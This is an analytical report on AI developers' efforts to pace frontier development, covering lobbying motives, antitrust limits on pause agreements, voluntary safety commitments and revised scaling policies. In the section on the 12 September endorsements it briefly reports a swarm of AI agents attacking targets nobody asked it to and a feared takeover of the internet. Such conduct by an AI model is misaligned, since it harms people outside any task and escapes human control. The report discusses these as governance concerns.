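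Yandle claimed that regulation lasts when it has both kinds of supporter. One group gives it a respectable public purpose, and the other has a financial reason to keep lobbying after the public has lost interest. The theory also helps explain the form rules take. The Sunday laws restricted the sale of alcohol but not its consumption, which benefited the bootleggers.

In 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI and described the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. A developer with mixed motives can be both a bootlegger and a Baptist, which makes its lobbying especially hard to judge.

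The critics who see mostly bootleggers have very different backgrounds. Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering in October 2025, almost a year before he challenged the companies to slow down by themselves. Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, argued in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that large companies use regulation to shut out start-ups. Their firm invests in start-ups, so they have a financial interest too. The writer Cory Doctorow, a critic of big technology companies, has long argued that warnings about all-powerful AI help to sell it, because a product that could end the world sounds very valuable.

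The best evidence for these critics is about prices. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the research company Morningstar that the price of processing a given amount of text with AI, at a given level of performance, has fallen by 97 percent since the end of 2024. It also reports that open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. Anthropic warned investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow. A company in that position would profit from almost any rule that held back cheaper rivals. Audits and compliance staff also take up a larger share of a small company's revenue.

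The critics' suspicions grew in September 2026, when Anthropic asked for new regulation and for permission to coordinate with its rivals. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

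But some of the proposed rules would hurt the companies that want them. A limit on how fast the most capable models can be developed binds the leaders first and gives everyone behind them time to catch up. A licence that every developer must buy, by contrast, is harder on smaller developers. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Asking whom a rule would burden is therefore more useful than guessing why a company supports it. The critics can fairly reply that exemptions may shrink later, when few people besides lobbyists are paying attention.

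The timing of Anthropic's request is also less suspicious than it looks, because the company had already asked regulators in 2024, two years before the share sale, to explain what safety cooperation the law permits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes that submission. However, Anthropic had commercial interests in 2024 too.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

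Another reply to the critics is that a self-serving motive need not make a rule bad. DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont disputed the evidence and helped to organise the industry against regulation, but in 1986 it began to support international limits. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries first to halve their use of CFCs and later to end it.

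DuPont had commercial reasons for the change. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and American producers feared that further national rules would hurt them while their European competitors kept selling CFCs. A treaty would bind both groups. CFCs had also become a cheap product that many firms could make. The substitutes were harder to produce and promised higher prices, and DuPont was well placed to sell them.

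Profit does not fully explain DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs. In early March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop, saying the science did not justify it. Later that month, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over much of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out production, which the treaty did not yet require. The new evidence and the fear of looking reckless seem to have moved the company further than the prospect of selling substitutes had.

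DuPont's profit motive did not undermine the treaty, because the limits rested on measurements that did not depend on the company's honesty. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. But such support can disappear quickly. DuPont had begun research on substitutes in the 1970s and largely abandoned it around 1981, when the Reagan administration made further regulation look unlikely. Its interest in a safer product depended on expecting a law, and it resumed the work when one again seemed likely.

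Once the treaty was in force, the incentive reversed. Producers that had built factories for the substitutes would have lost money if cheap CFCs had returned, so they had reason to defend the limits. Something similar happened when governments agreed in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a later generation of substitutes that warm the climate. Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, supported that agreement and had replacements to sell.

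AI companies have weaker reasons for such a conversion. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, while Anthropic told investors that AI tools provide substantially all of its revenue. Google and Meta are closer to DuPont in this respect. DuPont could also sell its customers a substitute refrigerant. No AI developer can yet offer a model that is as capable as current ones and known to be safe, and customers don't pay for slower development.

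When companies support a limit because it serves their profits, that support is most useful if governments act on it quickly. A company that expects strict rules, leads the field and has plenty of cash may back a limit this year, then oppose it when its growth stalls or its contracts fall due. If the limit is already law and the company has paid to comply, it has a reason to insist that its competitors pay too.

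### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

DuPont's rivals did not have to agree among themselves to make fewer CFCs, because governments imposed the limits. AI companies that made such an agreement privately would face Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which forbids every agreement "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) examines the problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

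Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, or in themselves, and do not consider the parties' justification. Competitors that agree to pause development are, in form, agreeing to supply less of something customers want.

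Felstead quotes the Supreme Court in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which said that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output in this way. But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because college sports teams cannot offer a competition without some common rules. It still struck down the limit on televised football games. AI developers would find it harder to use this exception, since each can sell its models without the others' help.

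The rule of reason might not protect them either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under that reasoning, a defendant can argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers, but no developer can count on that.

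The legal risk of a pause depends on how it works. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. The next table combines his analysis with Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*; the risk ratings are approximate.

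| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
| Companies share technical details of attacks, vulnerabilities and incidents | Low | The exchange does not cover prices, output or business plans |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Medium | The companies have no direct contract, but one company's failed test holds back another's product |
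| Companies discuss release dates or spending on training | High | The discussion could help them to limit output |
| Companies promise one another to pause | Highest | A court could treat the promise as illegal per se |
| A statute orders all of them to pause | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Commitments, notice to rivals, verification and penalties help a pause last, but they also create legal trouble because they help prove that the companies have an agreement. The law also weakens the penalties. Courts do not enforce illegal contracts, so a developer that lost its deposit after defecting could argue that the whole arrangement was void. Competitors would then lose the advantage that Schelling saw in the right to be sued, which is that it makes a promise credible.

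Restraint without a contract is legally safer. Courts do not treat parallel behaviour alone as proof of an agreement, so two companies may each slow down because each expects the other to race if it does not. The repeated games in the previous section work this way. But companies that cannot discuss terms will find it harder to agree on what counts as slow, or to clear up a false alarm.

### The broadcasters' code

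From the early 1950s, the National Association of Broadcasters had a voluntary code that restricted advertising on American television. It capped the minutes of commercials per hour and the number of interruptions, and it set standards for programmes, including those for children. Viewers saw fewer advertisements and broadcasters could charge more for each one, so people who objected to advertising on principle and people who wanted higher profits could both have supported the code.

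The Justice Department sued the association in 1979. In 1982 a federal judge, Harold Greene, held that one of the code's rules was illegal per se. The rule barred advertisers from promoting two or more unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute, which in effect made some of them buy more airtime than they wanted. Greene left the legality of the limits on advertising minutes to be decided at trial. The association settled before then and abandoned the entire code, including its rules on programmes, which the government had not challenged.

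So a case against one commercially useful clause ended public-interest standards that might have been lawful. AI companies would run the same risk if they put safety testing and release schedules in a single agreement, which is a reason to use separate agreements.

In 1990 Congress repaired some of the damage by limiting advertising during children's programmes and giving the television industry a three-year exemption from antitrust law so that it could discuss standards on violence. The exemption is a precedent for a narrow and temporary waiver, though Congress took eight years to grant it.

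### The waiver dispute of 2026

The government had no current general guidance on cooperation between competitors when the AI companies began to discuss a slowdown. The Justice Department and the FTC had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines in December 2024 and were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, had said that April he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep pursuing unlawful collaboration.

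In September Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, replied within days that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver for it. These positions conflict less than they seem to. Competitors can probably share information about dangerous behaviour under existing law, but the legal risk is much greater if they discuss how fast each of them will develop its next model.

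On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the complaint, which contains no leaked documents and alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. They also use his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, so asking for legal permission has become a risk.

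The plaintiffs still have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement and that it harmed them. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay, which does not look like the behavior of a cartel restricting supply. But the suit seeks three times the plaintiffs' losses, and even a weak case can lead a company's lawyers to forbid further talks with competitors.

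Officials have been willing to talk about safety but hostile to an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A month earlier he had cited almost weekly releases of new models as a sign of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A coordinated slowdown would make such releases less frequent.

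Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, was more welcoming. He thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety, and said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". According to Mondaq, he alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law if the sharing was properly designed. The department was considering similar guidance on AI safety. It can also review a proposed arrangement in advance and tell the companies whether it intends to challenge it.

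Two officials from the previous administration, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also rejected the case for an exemption, so the resistance comes from both parties. By October companies had approached both Congress and regulators about an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is far broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether a joint slowdown needed special protection.

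Guidance from the agencies would show how federal officials intend to use their own powers, and a court might find it persuasive, but it would not bind consumers or state attorneys general. Only Congress can create a new exemption. These limits also weaken Sacks's claim that OpenAI and Anthropic need no change in competition law. Each company can slow down alone without such a change, but the agreement he suggested between them is the kind that carries the greatest legal risk.

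The companies face less legal risk when they ask the government to restrain all of them. The consumers suing them do not object to that, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that orders developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, though he also thinks it is the least likely in the near term.

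Official encouragement does not protect competitors from antitrust law as a statute can. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved the scheme. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. A voluntary accord with the White House may make a federal prosecution unlikely, but it would not by itself protect developers from a private lawsuit if they also agreed among themselves how fast to develop AI.

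## What became of the developers' earlier safety commitments?

AI companies had made voluntary promises to the White House before the Accord. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Many developers made further promises at a summit in Seoul or wrote their own safety policies. By July 2026 there was enough evidence to see how companies treat promises that nobody can enforce.

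### The White House commitments of 2023

The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). They also promised to label AI-generated content, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. The eight commitments were generally meant to make products safe before release, but none named a test result that would require a company to delay or abandon a model.

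Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on about 76 percent, and the team settled the rest by discussion. Many disagreements arose because the promises were vague. For example, companies had promised to "advance privacy" without saying what would count.

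The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it describes.)

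A score of 1 meant that a company's own public documents showed it had kept the promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights. Some companies may therefore have scored 0 for promises they had kept. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

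Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments, because the White House created no way to monitor them. The scores also can't show whether a company behaved differently because of its promise. A lack of monitoring would be more damaging in a restraint agreement, where each company's willingness to hold back depends on what it can see the others doing.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

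The companies made further safety commitments in May 2024 at the AI summit in Seoul, which Britain co-chaired. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the new commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Twenty companies signed, including the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI.

Each company promised to define the threshold at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model reached that threshold. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

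The companies were also supposed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This was the easiest part to verify, since anyone can check whether a company has published a document, and probably the easiest to fulfil. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported in November, nine months after the deadline, that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published theirs.

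The 12 companies that did publish were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared their frameworks. It excluded companies' reports on individual models, on the grounds that a framework is a lasting commitment while a report may describe something a company did only once. The comparison can therefore show how good the promises are, but a company could do well in it without following its own framework.

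The promise not to develop a dangerous model is much harder to check. Each company chooses its own threshold, tests its own models against it and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. A company can keep the promise by setting the threshold very high, or by concluding that a new model falls just below it.

The frameworks did become a foundation for legal rules in California, New York and the European Union, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These rules have begun to require leading developers to publish a framework, but the most demanding promises remain voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers legal duties in California and the EU, and leaves practices that go beyond them to the company's own safety policy.

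### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains its pledge to pause at the "critical" risk level. In April 2025 OpenAI added a condition about its competitors. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "we may adjust our requirements".

The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* limits this freedom. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm its suspicion about the rival. It must then publicly acknowledge the change and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to prove that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

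The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. In the constructed example, the second developer to race adds only a quarter as much risk as the first. A company that counts only the risk it adds will find it much easier to justify weaker safeguards once a rival has weakened its own. Several companies could reason this way in turn, until the rest were only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

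Google DeepMind put a similar condition in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them.

Anthropic moved furthest from its earlier commitments. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. But the policy had always contained an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the first version, in 2023, let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it broadened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.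 The company said that in such a case it would also press the US government to act.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the implied promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix makes some of the company's restraint depend on its competitors. The appendix mostly concerns "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined at the time as able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

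| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall level of safety, and to delay until it can |
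| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's main reason was that a company that stopped alone could let developers with weaker protections take the lead. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

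In a separate explanation, Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and even a long laboratory trial left the matter unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

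Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a less obvious reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the old policy put enormous pressure on staff to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the opposite finding could have forced the company to stop. He didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable call, but he had felt the pressure himself. Any restraint agreement that relies on companies to test their own models would create the same pressure, and it would grow with how much a company stood to lose if its model crossed the limit.

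Critics thought Anthropic had given up something valuable. Williams and Freund argued that the old promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious, because pausing would have hurt the company. They also worried that other companies, many of which had copied Anthropic's policy, would use the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs. If the problem really was that no company could act alone, they wrote, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

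Williams and Freund still came to see the new version more favourably. Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in use, and it added regular public reports on the risks of its models, including some models that only its staff use. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred honesty to a promise the company would not keep.

However, the revision also changed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it is clearly ahead. In an assurance game, two companies with the old rule would both be careful until one saw the other slip. With the new rule, they could wait indefinitely for each other to go first, even if both would have matched a careful rival. Anthropic's demand for evidence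 makes this more likely, since a single secretive competitor can keep the promise from taking effect.

Karnofsky thinks some developers not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the idea that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma that better coordination could solve. The trailing state in Roussel and colleagues' model is similar, because it races even if it fully believes the leader's promise to pause.

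He also doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's two-week pause in August followed partly from its own safety rules, but it may have been too short to prove him wrong. Anthropic, which no longer promised to pause, also stopped some of its training that summer. By then it had made its wording on pauses somewhat firmer again. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, says that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that the appendix does not cover. This was still not a promise, so the wording of a policy was a poor guide to which company would stop.

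### Excuse or stabiliser?

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) argues that exceptions can make agreements last longer. It studies escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend a trade concession without breaking the treaty. Governments want such clauses because they cannot predict how strongly their own industries will demand protection. A government under extreme pressure can use the clause, accept a penalty and return to the agreement. Its partners tolerate this because they may need the clause themselves.

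If the penalty for escaping is too small, countries do it constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if the penalty is too large, a country in trouble abandons the agreement altogether.

The constructed example can show both failures. It has two developers that are unconcerned about disaster, have a discount factor of 0.7, and will race forever if either breaks their agreement. Racing normally earns a developer an extra 4, but in a rare crisis, perhaps when its investors threaten to leave, it earns an extra 12. The future benefit of keeping the agreement is about 9.3, so without an escape clause the first crisis would end the agreement. With a clause, the outcome depends on the penalty the developer incurs for each period of racing.

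| Price of using the clause | In a normal period | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Pays and races | Pays and races |
| Between 4 and about 9.3 | Holds back | Pays, races once and returns to the agreement |
| Above about 9.3 | Holds back | Breaks the agreement for good |

Rosendorff and Milner also find that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. This eases the bargaining problem Fearon described, because parties that can get temporary relief later have less reason to hold out for perfect terms now. A developer that doubts its rivals may likewise promise strong safeguards only if it can relax them when others cheat.

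The AI companies' escape clauses fit the theory only partly. A country uses an escape clause because of trouble at home, whereas OpenAI's clause depends on what a competitor does. OpenAI's clause is more like the threat to start racing again, except that the competitor may never have promised anything, so one careless outsider could release all the other companies from their commitments.

It is also unclear how much using the exception would hurt a company. OpenAI would have to admit publicly that it was lowering its standards. The nonprofit METR, which developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky, originally suggested a harsher requirement that the company tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now doubts that such an announcement would alarm anyone. He fears that other developers would instead learn that they could drop their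 promises once these became inconvenient.

A company can also rewrite its own policy whenever its board agrees, whereas a country cannot rewrite a treaty alone. Anthropic rewrote its policy before it needed its exception. A unilateral policy can therefore fail to bind a company even if its escape clause is carefully limited, because rewriting the policy may be easier than using the clause.

On this evidence, the existing clauses are closer to excuses for relaxing safeguards than to ways of keeping restraint stable, though they are fairly honest excuses. A similar clause could work better in a joint agreement if an outsider confirmed that a rival had cheated, the company using the clause lost something significant by doing so, and its stronger safeguards returned automatically once the rival complied.

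### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had a dispute over military contracts that Anthropic's rivals could take instead. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

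Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's condition on 23 February. The next day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it didn't give way by that Friday. The label would bar military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. According to the New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman then opened his own talks with the Pentagon, urged it not to punish Anthropic, and said OpenAI shared Anthropic's two objections. He announced a deal hours after Anthropic's deadline passed.

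It is unclear how much OpenAI conceded. The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. But about an hour later, according to Reason (2026), government official Jeremy Lewin wrote that the contract rested on "all lawful use", the condition xAI had accepted.

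Both descriptions can be true if OpenAI's limits mostly repeated existing law. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. AI News reports that OpenAI later revised the contract to clarify the restrictions on surveillance, which suggests that the first version was unclear.

Rivals took the business within days, at least one of them on the terms that Anthropic had refused. But Anthropic's refusal also won it customers. AI News reports a 295 percent jump in ChatGPT uninstalls, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States. This shows that refusing business can bring some compensation, though a jump in downloads doesn't necessarily mean lasting revenue.

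The greatest threat to Anthropic came from the Pentagon, the customer it had refused. The Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company, and the Pentagon applied its label, a step that Built In calls unprecedented against an American company. According to S&P Global, the Pentagon argued that it could not let a private firm dictate how the military uses its tools in an emergency. In the constructed example, a company that holds back alone only earns less than its rival. Anthropic was also punished, and that added risk makes it more dangerous to be the first company to hold back.

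Anthropic sued in March. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March, according to I Am Not The Product's *Anthropic Wins*, and ruled for the company in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that had supported the company in court. TechSpot reports that she ordered the government to withdraw the directives that blacklisted Anthropic.

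The ruling did not end the dispute. In early September a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The department had also designated Anthropic under another law, and Anthropic was challenging that designation in a different court. Axios expected the government to appeal the ruling.

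The case is an imperfect guide to restraint in developing AI because it concerned how one customer could use models that already existed. It does show how little a company can achieve by refusing alone when the buyer has other suppliers. A joint refusal would have left the Pentagon with fewer alternatives, but competitors that agree to refuse a customer's terms risk breaking antitrust law.

### Why keeping a promise may prove little

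A count of kept and broken promises can mislead if the promises required little change in behavior. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties even though nobody punishes them for cheating, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

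They compared this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She attends concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, and hears about the same number of mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

A treaty's *depth*, the equivalent of musical difficulty, is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because they make cheating more tempting. In an example by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. To sustain a 5 percent cut, each must threaten to punish cheating for two periods. Even a threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

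The scores that Wang and colleagues gave to individual promises fit this pattern.

| Promise to the White House | Companies that met it | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 | Information that companies have a commercial reason to publish |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | Membership of a government consortium |
| Share information with the government | 2 of 16 | An agreement that let a government institute test the models |
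| Run a programme to detect insider threats | At most 3 of 16 | Continuous monitoring of a company's own staff |

The pattern is only suggestive, because the more demanding promises are often also the ones that companies have reason to keep secret. A high score also doesn't always mean that a company did anything to keep its promise. Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average, 92 percent, but half of the companies had nothing to label because they made no models that produce sound or images. The other half still averaged 84 percent, a good result for a promise that required work, though most of them also helped to run the body that sets the labelling standard.

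Some voluntary promises do make a company do more than it otherwise would. Anthropic's policy required strong protection against people who trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons, and the company introduced these safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky believes that it would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities and sometimes blocked legitimate customers. He helped to run the policy he is judging, but the difficulties he describes are specific and plausible.

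The most demanding commitments did not last long enough to be tested. Anthropic's was to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers once its models reached certain thresholds. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of that happening within two years, and Karnofsky thought that providing this protection might have required the company to pause for years. Anthropic turned that level of security into a recommendation for the whole industry before the requirement applied, so a count of violations would not include the change.

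## What have rival developers agreed to since July 2026?

Between September and early December 2026, leading AI developers endorsed a slower pace, planned a joint standards body and promised the White House that outsiders would audit their safety controls. They did not agree on how much slower to go. Most of their leaders' statements about pace were endorsements, which commit a company to nothing. The promises that outsiders could later check were mostly about oversight.

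### The endorsements of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on the morning of 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face breach had shown that a swarm of AI agents could attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

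He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to show how powerful ones might go wrong. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believed an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company hosts embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

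The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Governments could then agree to test models before release, and after that to limit how fast AI improves itself. The hardest would substantially slow all AI development.

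Anthropic committed only to the first step. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Musk had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Early that afternoon, Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier development. That evening, Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

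Of the three who replied, only Altman added a commitment, saying that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. He said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because safety measures slow development. A company can easily claim to have met that standard, since nobody can observe how fast it would otherwise have gone.

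The endorsements may still have made each company more confident that its rivals were worried too, but they are weak evidence of what the companies will do. In the constructed example, a developer with L = 50 that has already decided to race gets 6 if its rival holds back and −4 if the rival races. It would therefore encourage its rival to slow down whatever its own plans were.

### The planned standards body

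On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis had proposed such a body in July. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) later reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

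The companies originally wanted the government to take part. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* for the Chinese business outlet Wallstreetcn, reports that the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. The draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

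The new body would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting accidents and certify auditors. It would also define what companies must do to fulfil their earlier voluntary promises, which could remove some of the vagueness that made compliance with the White House commitments of 2023 hard to score. In September its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some planners doubted CAISI had enough resources.

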